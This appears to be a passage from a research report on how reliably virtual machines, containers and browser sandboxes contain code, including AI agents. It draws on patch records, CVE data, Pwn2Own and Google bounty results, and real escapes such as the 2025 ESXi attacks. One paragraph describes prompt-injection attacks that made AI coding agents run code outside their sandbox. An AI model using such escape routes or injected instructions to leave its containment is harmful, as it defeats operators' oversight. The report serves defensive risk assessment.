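| e2b, self-hosted version | Firecracker flaw, April 2026 | At least 44 days |
| arrakis | Two Cloud Hypervisor flaws, 2026 | At least 7 and 90 days |
| Ubuntu's runc package | runc flaw from 2024 | More than 625 days |

The delays in the first row are zero because the developers keep a reported flaw secret until the fix is ready. The delay would be zero even if they had known about the flaw for months, so it isn't evidence that they work fast.

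gVisor's developers do things in a different order. They fix a flaw without publicity and request a CVE later. For four recent flaws the fix came out between 165 and 458 days before the CVE. Anyone who kept gVisor up to date was safe long before the flaw entered the catalogue. It also means that a count by publication date can place gVisor's flaws more than a year too late, and that the latest two years may be missing some that the developers have already fixed.

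e2b and arrakis are products for running AI-written code. Each specifies a particular version of its engine, and somebody has to change that setting before users receive a fix. arrakis adopted version 44 of Cloud Hypervisor in February 2025 and was still using it 471 days later, after 12 newer releases. The 471 days measure the age of that choice. The period in which arrakis lacked a fix for a publicly known flaw was shorter, at least 90 days for the host leak and at least 7 for the potential escape.

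Andronchik and Lokhmakov say that 399 days had passed since e2b last changed its version of Firecracker. That looks like an error, because the version is 1.14.1, which AWS's January 2026 bulletin lists as the release with the jailer fix. The evidence that e2b lacked the April fix is stronger, though the fix mattered only if e2b had switched on the optional device connection. Outsiders can't check which version of Firecracker e2b's own cloud service runs.

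The longest delay was in Ubuntu, an ordinary Linux distribution, which had left a 2024 runc flaw open in its standard package for more than 625 days. Ubuntu marked the three flaws of November 2025 "ignored" because adapting the fixes to its older version of runc would have been too intrusive. Debian's *CVE-2026-41579* lists a fix for the June 2026 flaw in the development version but none in two stable releases. Daytona, a container product for AI agents, avoids this problem because its standard installation gets runc from Docker, which had all the fixes. But an operator who installs Ubuntu's package instead gets the vulnerable version.

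The type of engine is a poor guide to how well a product is patched. Daytona was up to date even though it relies on containers, the weakest kind of boundary in the comparison, while arrakis, which relies on microVMs, lacked both Cloud Hypervisor fixes. Delays in patching are especially dangerous after a flaw is published, because attackers can read about it too.

### Empty and inconsistent records

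Libkrun, the engine in a product called microsandbox, has no CVEs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the most likely reason is that nobody has searched seriously for flaws. The developers might also have fixed some without requesting CVEs. A program of 72,000 lines is unlikely to have no security bugs. Statistical methods can derive a bound from zero events, but they require some measure of how many opportunities there were to observe one, and nobody has published such a measure for libkrun.

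A lack of recorded escape-class flaws can be weak evidence that an engine is secure. Cloud Hypervisor had none on record until 14 May 2026, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov list the flaw published that day among those present in the version that arrakis adopted in February 2025. The flaw was therefore present for at least 15 months before it was published. libkrun also has no escape-class flaws on record, but this is even weaker evidence because libkrun has had less attention than Cloud Hypervisor.

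A search can also find nothing when records exist. OSV was meant to be the study's main source, but searching it by package name returned nothing for four of the five engines. OSV does have an entry for Firecracker's April flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), converted from the central CVE record. An analyst who searched OSV only by package name would have concluded that Firecracker had no recorded flaws. But for runc, OSV had an advisory without a CVE number that a keyword search of the NVD had missed.

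The total also depends on when the search is run, because the NVD keeps adding kernel entries long after the events they describe. In one sample, the number of kernel CVEs for May 2025 rose from 28 to 86 in the six weeks between two searches. These late additions may partly explain why the total of 3,500 looks low.

Comparisons between suppliers are even less reliable. Kroah-Hartman argues that companies such as Apple and Microsoft request CVEs only for flaws they consider serious, whereas open-source projects have to report everything because they can't know how people will use their code. He has an interest in defending Linux's CVE count, but this difference in policy alone would make an open-source kernel look worse than a commercial one of equal quality.

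Severity scores vary as well, which limits their use for filtering out trivial entries. Cloud Hypervisor's host leak has scores of 7.2 and 9.1, and Firecracker's April flaw scores 8.7 on the current version of the standard scale and 7.5 on the previous one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also classifies the Firecracker flaw as a division by zero but describes it as a memory error. For the kernel, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for kernel.org as of 04/30/2026* (2026) puts the agreement between the NVD's ratings and those of the kernel's developers at 85.6%.

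Small disagreements over scores can determine whether a flaw is counted. Arnold lists four scores for Januscape, ranging from 7.8 to 9.3 across two versions of the scale. An analyst who counted only critical flaws, those that score 9 or more, would include it under only one of the four. With 11 engine flaws, an analyst can read every advisory and ignore the scores. The kernel has thousands of flaws, too many for that approach, so any estimate for containers depends heavily on how those flaws are filtered.

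## Success rates in hacking contests and bounty programmes

Hacking contests and some bounty programmes pay only after a researcher has demonstrated a working escape from a virtual machine or a container. Their results therefore show that someone can build one, which published flaws rarely do, since they show only where code might get out. The most useful public record comes from Pwn2Own, a contest that began in 2007.

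### How Pwn2Own works

Pwn2Own is run by the Zero Day Initiative, a branch of the security company Trend Micro that buys security flaws from researchers and passes them on to the suppliers. It announces the targets and prizes in advance. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026), published in March, listed 31 targets in ten categories for the contest in mid-May.

Under the 2026 rules of the Zero Day Initiative, contestants had to register a week before the contest and submit a separate entry for each target. A random draw set the order. Each contestant had three tries of ten minutes, all within half an hour. An attack on a virtual machine had to start inside the guest and run code on the host or in the hypervisor, so a successful entry was an escape in the strict sense. The standard for containers was much the same.

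Browser results are harder to interpret because the contest also pays for attacks that never leave the sandbox. These "renderer-only" entries take over the process that displays a web page but stay inside its restrictions. Only entries that reach the rest of the computer are evidence about the boundary.

The organisers record each entry as a success, a collision, a failure or a withdrawal. In a collision, the attack works but uses a flaw that the supplier or the organisers already knew about, often because an earlier contestant had used it, and the contestant usually gets less money. For containment purposes, a collision is still an escape, because the supplier's knowledge of the flaw did not stop the attack. After the contest, suppliers have 90 days to release a fix.

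### Results from 2016 to 2026

This table counts attempts to escape a virtual machine, a container or a browser sandbox. "Partial" means the attack worked but used a flaw that was already known, or in one case broke a rule. The last two columns show how many attempts worked, including partial successes, out of the number made.

| Year | VM attempts | Success | Partial | Failure | Containers | Browser sandboxes |
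|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 2017 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 2018 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 4 of 6 |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | – | 6 of 6 |
| 2020 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 of 1 |
| 2021 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 of 1 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 of 1 |
| 2023 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | – | none |
| 2024 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2025 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | none |
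| 2026 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 38 | 26 | 5 | 7 | 5 of 6 | 15 of 17 |

The browser count starts in 2018, and the container category began in 2024. Two entries, one in 2017 and one in 2019, started from a web page and escaped a virtual machine. The 2019 entry is counted under both browsers and virtual machines.

SecurityWeek reported that Pwn2Own's organisers first invited contestants to escape from a virtual machine in 2016, offering a $75,000 bonus for escaping VMware's product. Nobody signed up. In eWeek's *Pwn2own Day 1 Exploits* (2016), Christopher Budd of Trend Micro attributed this to the amount of research required and predicted that people would enter the following year.

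In 2017, two Chinese teams escaped from VMware Workstation, which runs virtual machines on an ordinary PC. The prize was $100,000, according to CIO. Childs (2017), in *The Results*, reports that one team, from 360 Security, demonstrated its escape in 90 seconds but wouldn't say how long the research had taken. The failure in that year's row was 360 Security's attempt to add an optional VMware escape to an attack on Adobe Flash. Childs still recorded the Flash attack as a win.

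The 2018 contest had one virtual machine entry, against Oracle's VirtualBox. *Welcome to Pwn2Own 2018* (Childs, 2018) lists it as a partial success, and an organiser told eWeek that the entry hadn't fully complied with the rules. In 2019 all four attempts worked, two against VirtualBox and two against Workstation, according to *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2019* (Childs, 2019).

The jump to seven attempts in 2021 came mostly from six entries against Parallels Desktop, a hypervisor for Apple computers. Five of the six worked (Childs, 2021, *Pwn2Own 2021*). In 2022 only one team entered the category, with a VirtualBox escape (Childs, 2022, *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2022*). VMware (2022) said that there had been some interest in its two products but that nobody had registered by the deadline.

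One of those two products was ESXi, which companies install directly on their servers to run large numbers of virtual machines. It is closer than Workstation to the software that a cloud provider or an AI company would use. STAR Labs, a Singapore security company, tried to escape from ESXi in 2024 and failed (Childs, 2024, *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024*). In 2025 Nguyen Hoang Thach, from the same company, became the first person to do so at Pwn2Own (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). Corentin Bayet also escaped the next day, using two flaws, one of which Childs reports had already been used in an earlier entry.

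Broadcom, which owns VMware, acknowledged both escapes and a third, from Workstation, according to Computer Weekly's *Hacking contest exposes VMware security*. Patches weren't yet available when the article appeared, and some customers with older licences might never get them.

ESXi again had two entrants in May 2026. One ran out of time. The other, Thach, succeeded and also ran code in a second virtual machine on the same host, which raised the prize from $150,000 to $200,000 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). VMware later thanked STAR Labs for helping to address the flaw.

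The drop from seven virtual machine attempts in 2025 to two in 2026 reflects a change in the organisers' list of targets, not a sudden improvement in security. VirtualBox and Workstation, which drew five of the seven attempts in 2025, were no longer on the list. ESXi drew two attempts in each year.

Every container escape at the contest has involved either Docker Desktop or the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. STAR Labs broke out of Docker Desktop, the version of Docker for personal computers, in 2024 and again in 2025. Childs describes the 2024 attack as the contest's first Docker escape. The NVIDIA toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors, so it is common on machines that run AI models. One team escaped through it in 2025. There were three attempts in 2026, and Childs records a success and a failure on the first day and another success on the second.

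Attempts on browser sandboxes have become rare. There were 12 in 2018 and 2019 but only five in the seven contests since, all of them successful. The five include a 2022 attack on Firefox, counted because its $100,000 prize fits a sandbox escape. Most browser contestants now choose the renderer-only option, which offers a prize without requiring a sandbox escape. Of the six browser entries on the 2026 schedule, five were renderer-only. The sixth, an attack on Microsoft Edge, escaped the sandbox and earned $175,000.

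The 2026 contest also had a category for AI coding agents. Contestants had to get the agent to read hostile content, such as a web page or a code repository, that made it run code outside its intended sandbox and permissions. Ten of the 11 attempts worked, although five of the ten were collisions, including all four against Anthropic's Claude products. Nearly every entrant therefore got past the default protections on three popular products. But the attackers were people outside the agent, so the results don't show how an agent would fare if it tried to get out by itself.

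### Why most attempts work

Of the 38 attempts on virtual machines, 31 worked, which is 82%. In the whole 2026 contest, which covered everything from databases to Windows, 36 of the 44 entries that reached the stage worked, which is also 82%. Hypervisors and AI databases are surely not equally hard to attack. People probably enter once they have an attack that works on their own machines, and roughly one such attack in five then fails during the contest. If so, the 82% doesn't mean that a virtual machine stops fewer than one attacker in five.

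Suppose 60 teams spend several months looking for a way out of a hypervisor. Six of them find one and enter the contest, and five of the six succeed on stage. The success rate per entry is 83%, but only 8% of all the teams demonstrated an escape. The second figure is much closer to what the operator of a sandbox would like to know, but nobody can calculate it for a real product, because teams that find nothing don't report their attempts.

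Patches also disable some working attacks shortly before the contest. Gorenc (2017) writes in *Pwn2Own 2017* that suppliers released patches the day before that year's event, causing several entrants to withdraw immediately. VMware released two patches in the week before the event, after several months without any. Teams have also reported flaws to suppliers shortly before a contest, hoping to ruin a rival's entry. In 2018, other contestants withdrew after registering, some because of patches released the day before.

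Such withdrawals make the software look stronger than it is on an ordinary day, because the contest tests it just after the supplier has made a special effort. How many involved virtual machines is unclear, because the organisers often don't name the target. From 2019 on, the results name the target in only six withdrawals. One involved a car, and the other five, all in 2026, involved renderer-only browser attacks, Red Hat Linux and LM Studio, a program for running AI models on a personal computer.

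Failed attempts are also limited evidence that a target is secure, because a contestant fails if the attack doesn't work within the time limit, even if the flaw behind it is real. The one failure of 2020 was an attempt on Workstation by the French company Synacktiv. *Pwn2Own Day Two* (Childs, 2020) reports that the organisers later examined the flaw, found it valid and bought it. In 2018 a team attacking Apple's Safari browser succeeded on its fourth try, one more than the rules allowed, according to SecurityWeek. The organisers bought that research too. An attacker who is already inside a virtual machine and has a week could try again, unless the failed attempts crashed something and attracted attention.

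The 38 attempts aren't independent either. STAR Labs made 11 of them, including three of the failures. Two people, Thach and Bayet, account for all three ESXi escapes. If a few specialists changed jobs, results over the next few years could look quite different even if the software stayed the same.

The 2026 contest also ruled out attacks on several optional components of its virtual machine targets, including 3D acceleration and an older type of emulated network card. An operator who has these components switched on is running a weaker system than the contestants faced.

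Collisions offer a rough clue to how many flaws remain, because researchers who work separately will probably find the same flaws more often when few easy ones are left. Of the 31 working attacks on virtual machines, only four involved a flaw that somebody already knew about, compared with half of the working attacks on coding agents in 2026. So hypervisors may well have more undiscovered flaws than coding agents, at least among those that specialists can find. The comparison is loose, because the hypervisor attacks were spread over four products and ten years, which left fewer chances for two people to bring the same flaw.

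The number of years in which somebody escaped is a more useful measure than the success rate, because it doesn't depend on how many others tried and gave up. Counting the partial success of 2018, at least one contestant has escaped from a virtual machine at every one of these contests since 2017. Contestants attacked VirtualBox every year from 2018 to 2025 and escaped in seven of those eight years. This measure still reflects the best-prepared people in the world, who could choose when to attack. An operator who expects a hostile program as capable as these contestants should assume that a desktop hypervisor will have a usable way out in most years.

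### Targets that nobody attempted

Microsoft's Hyper-V has carried the largest virtualization prize in recent years, but no contestant has attempted it at any of these contests since 2017. The schedule that Childs published before the 2026 contest lists two entries in the virtualization category, both against ESXi. It lists none against KVM or the three products in the container category (containerd, Docker Engine and Firecracker).

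| Hypervisor | Attempts, 2016–2026 | Worked | Usual top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualBox | 17 | 15 | $35,000 to $40,000 |
| VMware Workstation | 10 | 8 | $70,000 to $100,000 |
| Parallels Desktop | 6 | 5 | $40,000 |
| VMware ESXi | 5 | 3 | $150,000 |
| KVM | 0 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Hyper-V | 0 | 0 | $100,000 to $250,000 |

The two zeros at the bottom are hardly evidence of Hyper-V's strength, because nobody tried to escape from it. Hyper-V may be harder to escape from than VirtualBox, but a contestant might also avoid it because they know VMware's software better, they have a buyer who pays more, or a patch has broken their working attack. A failed attempt would be at least weak evidence that the boundary is difficult to cross.

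ESXi shows how quickly a record without successful attacks can change. In 2022 it had a prize of $150,000 and no entrants, and an attempt in 2024 failed. Three of the four entrants in the next two contests succeeded, counting Thach once for each year, so the earlier record didn't show that ESXi was beyond contestants' reach. The prize for a basic escape was the same in 2022, 2025 and 2026, so a larger reward can't explain the change.

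The 2026 results are also harder to interpret because the organisers may have turned away some relevant entries. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reports that submissions rose by 450%, which it attributes to AI, and that for the first time in the contest's 19 years, researchers with working attacks couldn't get a place. Some published their findings instead, and Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* says these concerned Firefox, NVIDIA's software and AI platforms. Neither outlet mentions a rejected attack on Hyper-V or Firecracker, but such an attack would go unreported if the researcher kept quiet.

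This matters particularly for Firecracker, the usual choice for isolating AI-written code. Its supplier, Amazon Web Services, co-sponsored the 2026 contest so that the organisers could raise the reward to $100,000. The lack of entrants is weak evidence about Firecracker's security, and the two escape-class flaws published earlier in the year are better evidence.

### Prizes as a guide to cost

The prize a team accepts is a rough ceiling on what its escape cost to produce. Teams have delivered VirtualBox escapes year after year for $40,000 or less. In 2024, three of the four successful VirtualBox teams received only $20,000 each because they demonstrated their escapes after the first winner. An experienced team's cost in wages and equipment is therefore unlikely to be many times that amount. It could be somewhat higher than the prize, since a win also brings publicity and, according to Gorenc,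 usually a few job offers.

A team's expected winnings are lower than the advertised prize. Suppose a team thinks its ESXi escape has an 80% chance of working on stage. It also has an even chance of going second, in which case it might get half the money. With a prize of $150,000, its expected winnings are 0.8 × (0.5 × $150,000 + 0.5 × $75,000), or $90,000. The risk of a collision lowers this further. Bayet received $112,500 in 2025 because one of the two flaws in his attack was already known.

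An unclaimed prize is much harder to interpret. The $250,000 prize for a Hyper-V escape may have gone unclaimed because an escape costs more than that to develop, or because other buyers would pay more for one. Winning at Pwn2Own means handing over the details, and a government or a criminal group might pay more for an escape that the supplier doesn't know about.

Prizes depend on what the organisers want to attract and on who is paying, so they don't rank products by difficulty either. The 2026 contest in Berlin offered $50,000 for an escape from KVM, while Google's own programme offered five times as much. A researcher who had found an escape that spring would have had an obvious reason to submit it to Google instead.

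All these figures are for human labour, mostly by small teams with years of practice. They measure what it costs to hire or reward such people, which helps show who could afford an attack. They don't apply directly to an attacker that can run many copies of itself.

### Google's kernel and KVM programmes

Bounty programmes run all year, so they avoid some peculiarities of a three-day contest. Google has two that are relevant to containment, one that pays for attacks on the Linux kernel and one that pays for escapes through KVM.

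The kernel programme grew out of a bounty that Google launched in 2020 for its Kubernetes service. Google raised the maximum reward to $50,000 in 2021, $91,000 in February 2022 and $133,000 in August 2022. By 2023 researchers had submitted 42 working kernel exploits and Google had paid out $1.8 million, or about $43,000 per exploit if all the money went to those 42. These figures are old, but they were an early sign that a steady supply of kernel exploits was available at that price.

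In the year before Google's review, 60% of submissions exploited a single component, io_uring, which speeds up reading and writing data. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences also used it. Google responded by restricting io_uring in its own products. As with Xen, an operator who switched off one feature would have avoided a large share of the known attacks, although researchers may well have looked for flaws elsewhere if io_uring had been unavailable.

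Google then renamed the kernel part of the programme kernelCTF and changed how it worked. Under an early version of the rules, a researcher had to break into a test machine and retrieve a secret "flag" as proof. These rules make the number of submissions a poor measure of how many ways in exist. On the main target, which ran a recent long-term version of Linux, only the first successful submission for each kernel version earned a reward, and Google installed a new version every two to four weeks. That allowed for between 13 and 26 winners a year, however many working attacks researchers had. A rising total could mean that Google was updating more often.

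The programme also accepts flaws that the kernel's developers have already fixed, if the fix hasn't reached the test machine. This makes the results less useful as a count of zero-days but more realistic for operators, many of whom run kernels weeks or months behind. Google paid a $10,000 bonus for an attack that worked in at least 90% of runs, which suggests that it couldn't take such reliability for granted.

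The KVM programme, kvmCTF, began in 2024. Participants book a time slot, log in to a virtual machine in Google's laboratory and try to attack its host through a flaw in KVM that has no fix yet. Kovacs, in *Google Offering $250,000 for Full VM Escape in New KVM Bug Bounty*, gives the rewards:

| What the participant achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full escape from the virtual machine | $250,000 |
| Writing to any chosen place in memory | $100,000 |
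| Reading from any chosen place, or writing with less control | $50,000 |
| Crashing or stalling the host | up to $20,000 |
| Reading with less control | up to $10,000 |

Google pays more than 12 times as much for a full escape as for a crash, even though the same flaw might be behind both, which suggests how large the gap between a flaw and an escape can be. The programme covers only KVM itself, so an escape through the software that imitates a disk or a network card wouldn't qualify.

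In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported that Google had paid its top reward, $250,000, for Januscape, the KVM flaw that depends on nested virtualization. It was unclear from Arnold's post whether anyone had used the flaw to do more than crash a host. If Ars Technica is right about the sum, someone almost certainly had, because Google pays at most $20,000 for a crash. Januscape would then count as a demonstrated escape rather than just an escape-class flaw. However, the evidence for the payment is a news report, and the researcher's full attack isn't public.

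According to Ars Technica, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 16 years. So it existed both in 2024, when Google first offered $250,000 for an escape from KVM, and in May 2026, when nobody entered the KVM contest in Berlin. An analyst who checked either record that spring would have found no sign of it. The flaw might not have won the Pwn2Own prize, which would have depended on whether the contest machines had nested virtualization switched on.

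The nesting requirement greatly reduces the number of exposed hosts, but the other requirements aren't demanding. Arnold explains that an attacker needs administrator rights inside the guest, or some other way to load code into the guest's kernel. Operators often give an AI agent those rights over its own virtual machine because they expect the hypervisor to contain whatever the agent does there. Code in an unprivileged container can't use the flaw because it isn't allowed to start virtual machines.

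All seven Ubuntu versions on Arnold's list were vulnerable, the oldest from 2014. On 11 July, five days after the flaw became public, none had yet been fixed.

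## Breaches found in real attacks

Spies and criminals keep their escapes secret. An escape becomes public only if somebody notices the attack, works out which flaw the attackers used and tells the supplier, and the supplier then admits that the flaw was already in use. The record of real attacks is therefore much thinner than the record of published flaws, but it shows which boundaries people have thought worth breaking.

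### How an exploited flaw becomes known

Chance plays a large part in which attacks are discovered. Between July 2024 and February 2025, somebody uploaded several suspicious image files to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files for malware. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of 2025, reports that Google's analysts followed a lead from Meta and found that the images were built to exploit a flaw in software on Samsung phones. Google still hasn't confirmed that anyone used the flaw before a patch existed.

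Stone (2020) reviewed the 20 zero-days that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had recorded for 2019. Suppliers of the attacked products were credited with finding only one, jointly with an outside researcher. Suppliers seem best placed to spot attacks on their own products because they receive the most data from those products, so either they weren't looking or they were finding exploits and not disclosing them.

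Stone adds, based on anecdotes, that people sometimes report an exploited flaw as an ordinary bug. The flaw then gets a patch and perhaps a CVE, and an analyst would count it as published but never exploited.

### What the two main lists include

Google's count includes a zero-day only if somebody used it maliciously, so a contest demonstration doesn't qualify. The count draws on Google's own research and on outside reports, some of which Google can't confirm. Each flaw is counted once, however many attacks use it. A single flaw that criminals use against hundreds of companies therefore adds one to the total, while an attack on a phone that needs three flaws adds three.

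The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) since November 2021. It includes flaws regardless of whether the attack or the patch came first. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each flaw to have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy. An entry doesn't prove that anyone suffered a breach, because attempts count as exploitation, even against a honeypot, a decoy computer that defenders set up to attract attackers.

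Beardsley, who ran the catalogue at CISA, writes in *KEVology* that a flaw must also matter to the civilian side of the US government. *KEVology* also explains why the requirement for a remedy excludes some serious flaws. The Windows flaw BlackLotus was still missing from the catalogue in early 2026 because CISA had no straightforward fix to order and could not realistically tell agencies to stop using Windows. The requirement for a CVE excludes other flaws. In late 2025 Google obtained an attack on a SonicWall remote-access device. The attack relied partly on a flaw that SonicWall had patched in March 2024 without requesting a CVE.

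By the end of 2025 the KEV had 1,484 entries, 245 of them added that year, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). Some of the 245 vulnerabilities were older, including one added in December with a CVE number from 2018. Using the date of entry as the date of attack would therefore date some breaches years too late.

The rules around the catalogue have also changed. Beardsley points out that even a doubtful entry used to force more than 100 federal agencies to act. Under a directive that CISA (2026) announced in June, KEV status is only one of four factors that determine how urgently an agency must patch, and ExecutiveGov reports that the directive revokes the earlier one. If a listing now creates less work for agencies, CISA may add flaws more readily, which would make later years look worse than earlier ones.

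The KEV's main drawback for a study of containment is that its entries have no field for the boundary that failed, so an analyst has to read the descriptions. Beardsley calculated that 483 of the 1,488 entries on 14 January 2026 would let an attacker take over a system directly across a network, without a login or a user's mistake. Flaws in virtual machine boundaries will mostly be among the other thousand, since the attacker must already be running code inside the virtual machine, but so will many flaws unrelated to isolation.

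### Google's counts for 2023 to 2025

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero-days, latest count | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Share in business products | 37% | 46% | 48% |
| Number in operating systems | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| Number in mobile devices | 17 | 9 | 15 |

The last two rows overlap because a phone's operating system belongs in both. The 37% comes from Paganini (2025), *Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracked 75 actively exploited zero-day flaws*. Google calculated it when its total for 2023 was slightly lower.

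Of the zero-days in 2025, 43 were in products for organisations and 47 in products for individual users. About half of the 43 were in security and networking products, such as firewalls. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the total, down steeply from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think browsers have become harder to attack and attackers have become better at hiding, but the count doesn't show how much of the fall is due to each.

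Google's yearly counts of zero-days exploited in the wild keep changing after publication. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gave 97 for 2023. The figure was 98 a year later and is 100 in the latest review. The 2024 count was originally 75 (SecurityWeek, *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*) and is now 78. The 2021 count seems to have fallen. Stone and Sadowski put it at 106 and called it the record, but the latest review treats 2023's 100 as the record, so Google must have removed at least six from 2021.

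A count's scope affects the total more than these corrections do. Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022) counted only 58 zero-days for the same year, probably in large part because the team tracked only the kinds of product it researched.

The rise from 78 to 90 zero-days is too small to show a trend. If zero-days turned up independently at a constant rate, the difference between two such years would have a standard deviation of about 13 (the square root of 78 + 90). The real variation is probably larger because attackers often use several flaws together.

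### How many broke an isolation boundary

Google doesn't publish a total for isolation boundaries, so any total depends on which flaws are counted. A reasonable rule is to count a flaw if Google's review describes it as a browser sandbox escape, or if the vendor's advisory describes it as part of a virtual machine escape.

For 2025 this gives eight flaws: five browser sandbox escapes named by Charrier and colleagues, and the three VMware ESXi flaws of March 2025. Google's review doesn't list the ESXi flaws individually, but they fit its definition of a zero-day. If the review's total includes all eight, they make up about 9% of it. The ESXi flaws worked together as one escape route, so the number of separate routes is closer to six.

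The figure could reasonably be higher. Attackers often use an operating system flaw to escape a restricted process, and in at least two of the five browser cases they also needed a flaw in a driver or the kernel. Adding every operating system flaw would raise the share to about half. That share is too high for virtual machines, which have their own kernels, but an operator who relies on containers should take it seriously.

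All five browser escapes went through parts of the operating system or the software for the graphics hardware, according to Charrier and colleagues. None used a flaw in the general design of the browser's sandbox. As with most of the Qubes bulletins, the flaws were in components that the sandbox's developers hadn't written.

The sources describe fewer cases from earlier years. The same review mentions two flaws from 2023 in the browser sandbox itself, and CyberInsider describes one from 2024, a Windows flaw that attackers combined with another in Firefox. The counts of two for 2023, one for 2024 and five for 2025 don't show that sandbox escapes are becoming more common, because the 2025 review had a special section on them and would naturally name more. None of these cases involved gVisor or Firecracker, but far fewer investigators can examine attacks on those two than attacks on Chrome.

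### The VMware ESXi flaws of March 2025

On 4 March 2025 Broadcom announced three flaws in VMware products, including the ESXi server hypervisor, and said it had information that attackers were already using them. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-005* (2025) explains that someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could run code on the host, so this was an escape in the strict sense. The most serious of the three flaws scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. A copy of the advisory at CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, credits Microsoft's threat intelligence team with reporting that flaw and gives no workaround, so patching was the only remedy.

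CISA added that flaw to the KEV the same day and gave federal agencies until 25 March to deal with it, according to the vulnerability database GCVE. Broadcom didn't say who had used the flaws, against whom or for how long.

Some of that came out ten months later. SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure* (2026) reports on a December 2025 intrusion that the security company Huntress investigated. The attackers came in through a compromised VPN, a remote-access connection, and took over a powerful administrator account before they used the escape. They then installed a backdoor on the hypervisor. Huntress thought ransomware was the likely aim.

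Dates inside the attackers' files suggest that they built the escape in about February 2024 and one of its supporting tools in November 2023. If so, a working ESXi escape existed for about a year before the patch, and probably already existed when STAR Labs failed to demonstrate one at Pwn2Own in 2024. A company that installed every update the day it was released would have been vulnerable the whole time.

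The evidence for the year is moderately good. Developers can alter the dates in their files, and those dates show when the tool was made, not when it was first used. Broadcom's statement establishes only that somebody had used the flaws by 4 March 2025. But the tool worked on 155 ESXi builds, from version 5.1 to 8.0, which suggests its developer had time and money.

On 8 January 2026, after the patch had been published, more than 30,000 ESXi systems reachable from the internet still appeared vulnerable to the most serious flaw. In February CISA confirmed that ransomware groups were using another of the three flaws, according to Help Net Security's *CISA confirms exploitation of VMware ESXi flaw by ransomware attackers*. The escape had spread from a well-funded developer to ordinary criminals within about two years.

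### Malware for disconnected networks

Attackers have also breached air-gapped networks, which are physically disconnected from other networks. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed the public cases and counted 17 sets of malware built over some 15 years for use on such networks. The best known is Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. In 2024 ESET described two more sets, which a group it calls GoldenJackal had used against an embassy and a government organisation in Europe.

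All 17 relied on USB drives that people carried across the gap. Academic researchers have sent data out of isolated computers by sound, light and radio waves, but ESET found no case of real attackers doing so. The attacks relied on movements of people and equipment that the operators allowed, so operators can do a good deal to prevent such attacks by restricting what staff may bring in and take out.

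About one known toolset a year is a low number for the whole world, but we can't calculate a breach rate from it, because nobody has published how many disconnected networks exist or how many attackers have tried to get into them. One toolset may also have reached many networks or none. Attacks on these networks are especially hard to detect, because a disconnected computer can't send reports to a security company. The known cases were mostly attempts by outsiders to get in and steal information. A program confined inside from the start would face a different problem, though the outsiders also had to get the stolen data back across the gap.

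### Why the true numbers are higher

All these counts are lower bounds on the number of flaws used in attacks. If attackers use 100 zero-days a year and defenders detect 20% of them one year and 30% the next, the published count rises from 20 to 30 even though attackers used the same number. Dividing the count by the detection rate would give the true number, but nobody knows the detection rate. Six known ways out of a boundary would imply 12 in total if defenders detect half of them, and 60 if they detect a tenth.

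Project Zero's count of zero-day vulnerabilities exploited in real attacks rose from 20 in 2019 to 58 in 2021. The team acknowledged that detection and disclosure had improved, but it is unknown how much of the increase those improvements explain.

The number of zero-days found in a year can depend heavily on a few people. In 2019, Google researcher Clément Lecigne found seven and the security company Kaspersky found four, together more than half of the total. If they had been working on something else that year, the total would have been much lower, and the world would have looked considerably safer than it was.

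Attacks are also harder to detect on some products than on others. Stone found no Android zero-day on record between mid-2014 and 2019, when documents, rather than a captured attack, revealed one. Stone didn't believe attackers had ignored billions of phones for five years. Android protects users by strictly isolating apps, but this also keeps out security software that might have detected an attack. Charrier and colleagues describe a similar gap for firewalls and routers, most of which can't run monitoring software, and think their count of 14 zero-days in such devices is too low. Hypervisors have a related weakness, because an intruder who controls one operates beneath any security software running inside the virtual machines.

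Attackers have good reason to use an expensive exploit sparingly, because each use gives defenders another chance to capture it. A patch can then make it worthless against anyone who updates. Google attributed 42 of the 90 zero-days of 2025 to types of attacker. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that 18 belonged definitely or probably to commercial surveillance companies and 15 to state espionage groups, and that criminals used nine. Lecigne told the outlet that most of the surveillance companies Google tracks sell mainly to governments. Such customers choose their targets carefully and prefer not to be noticed.

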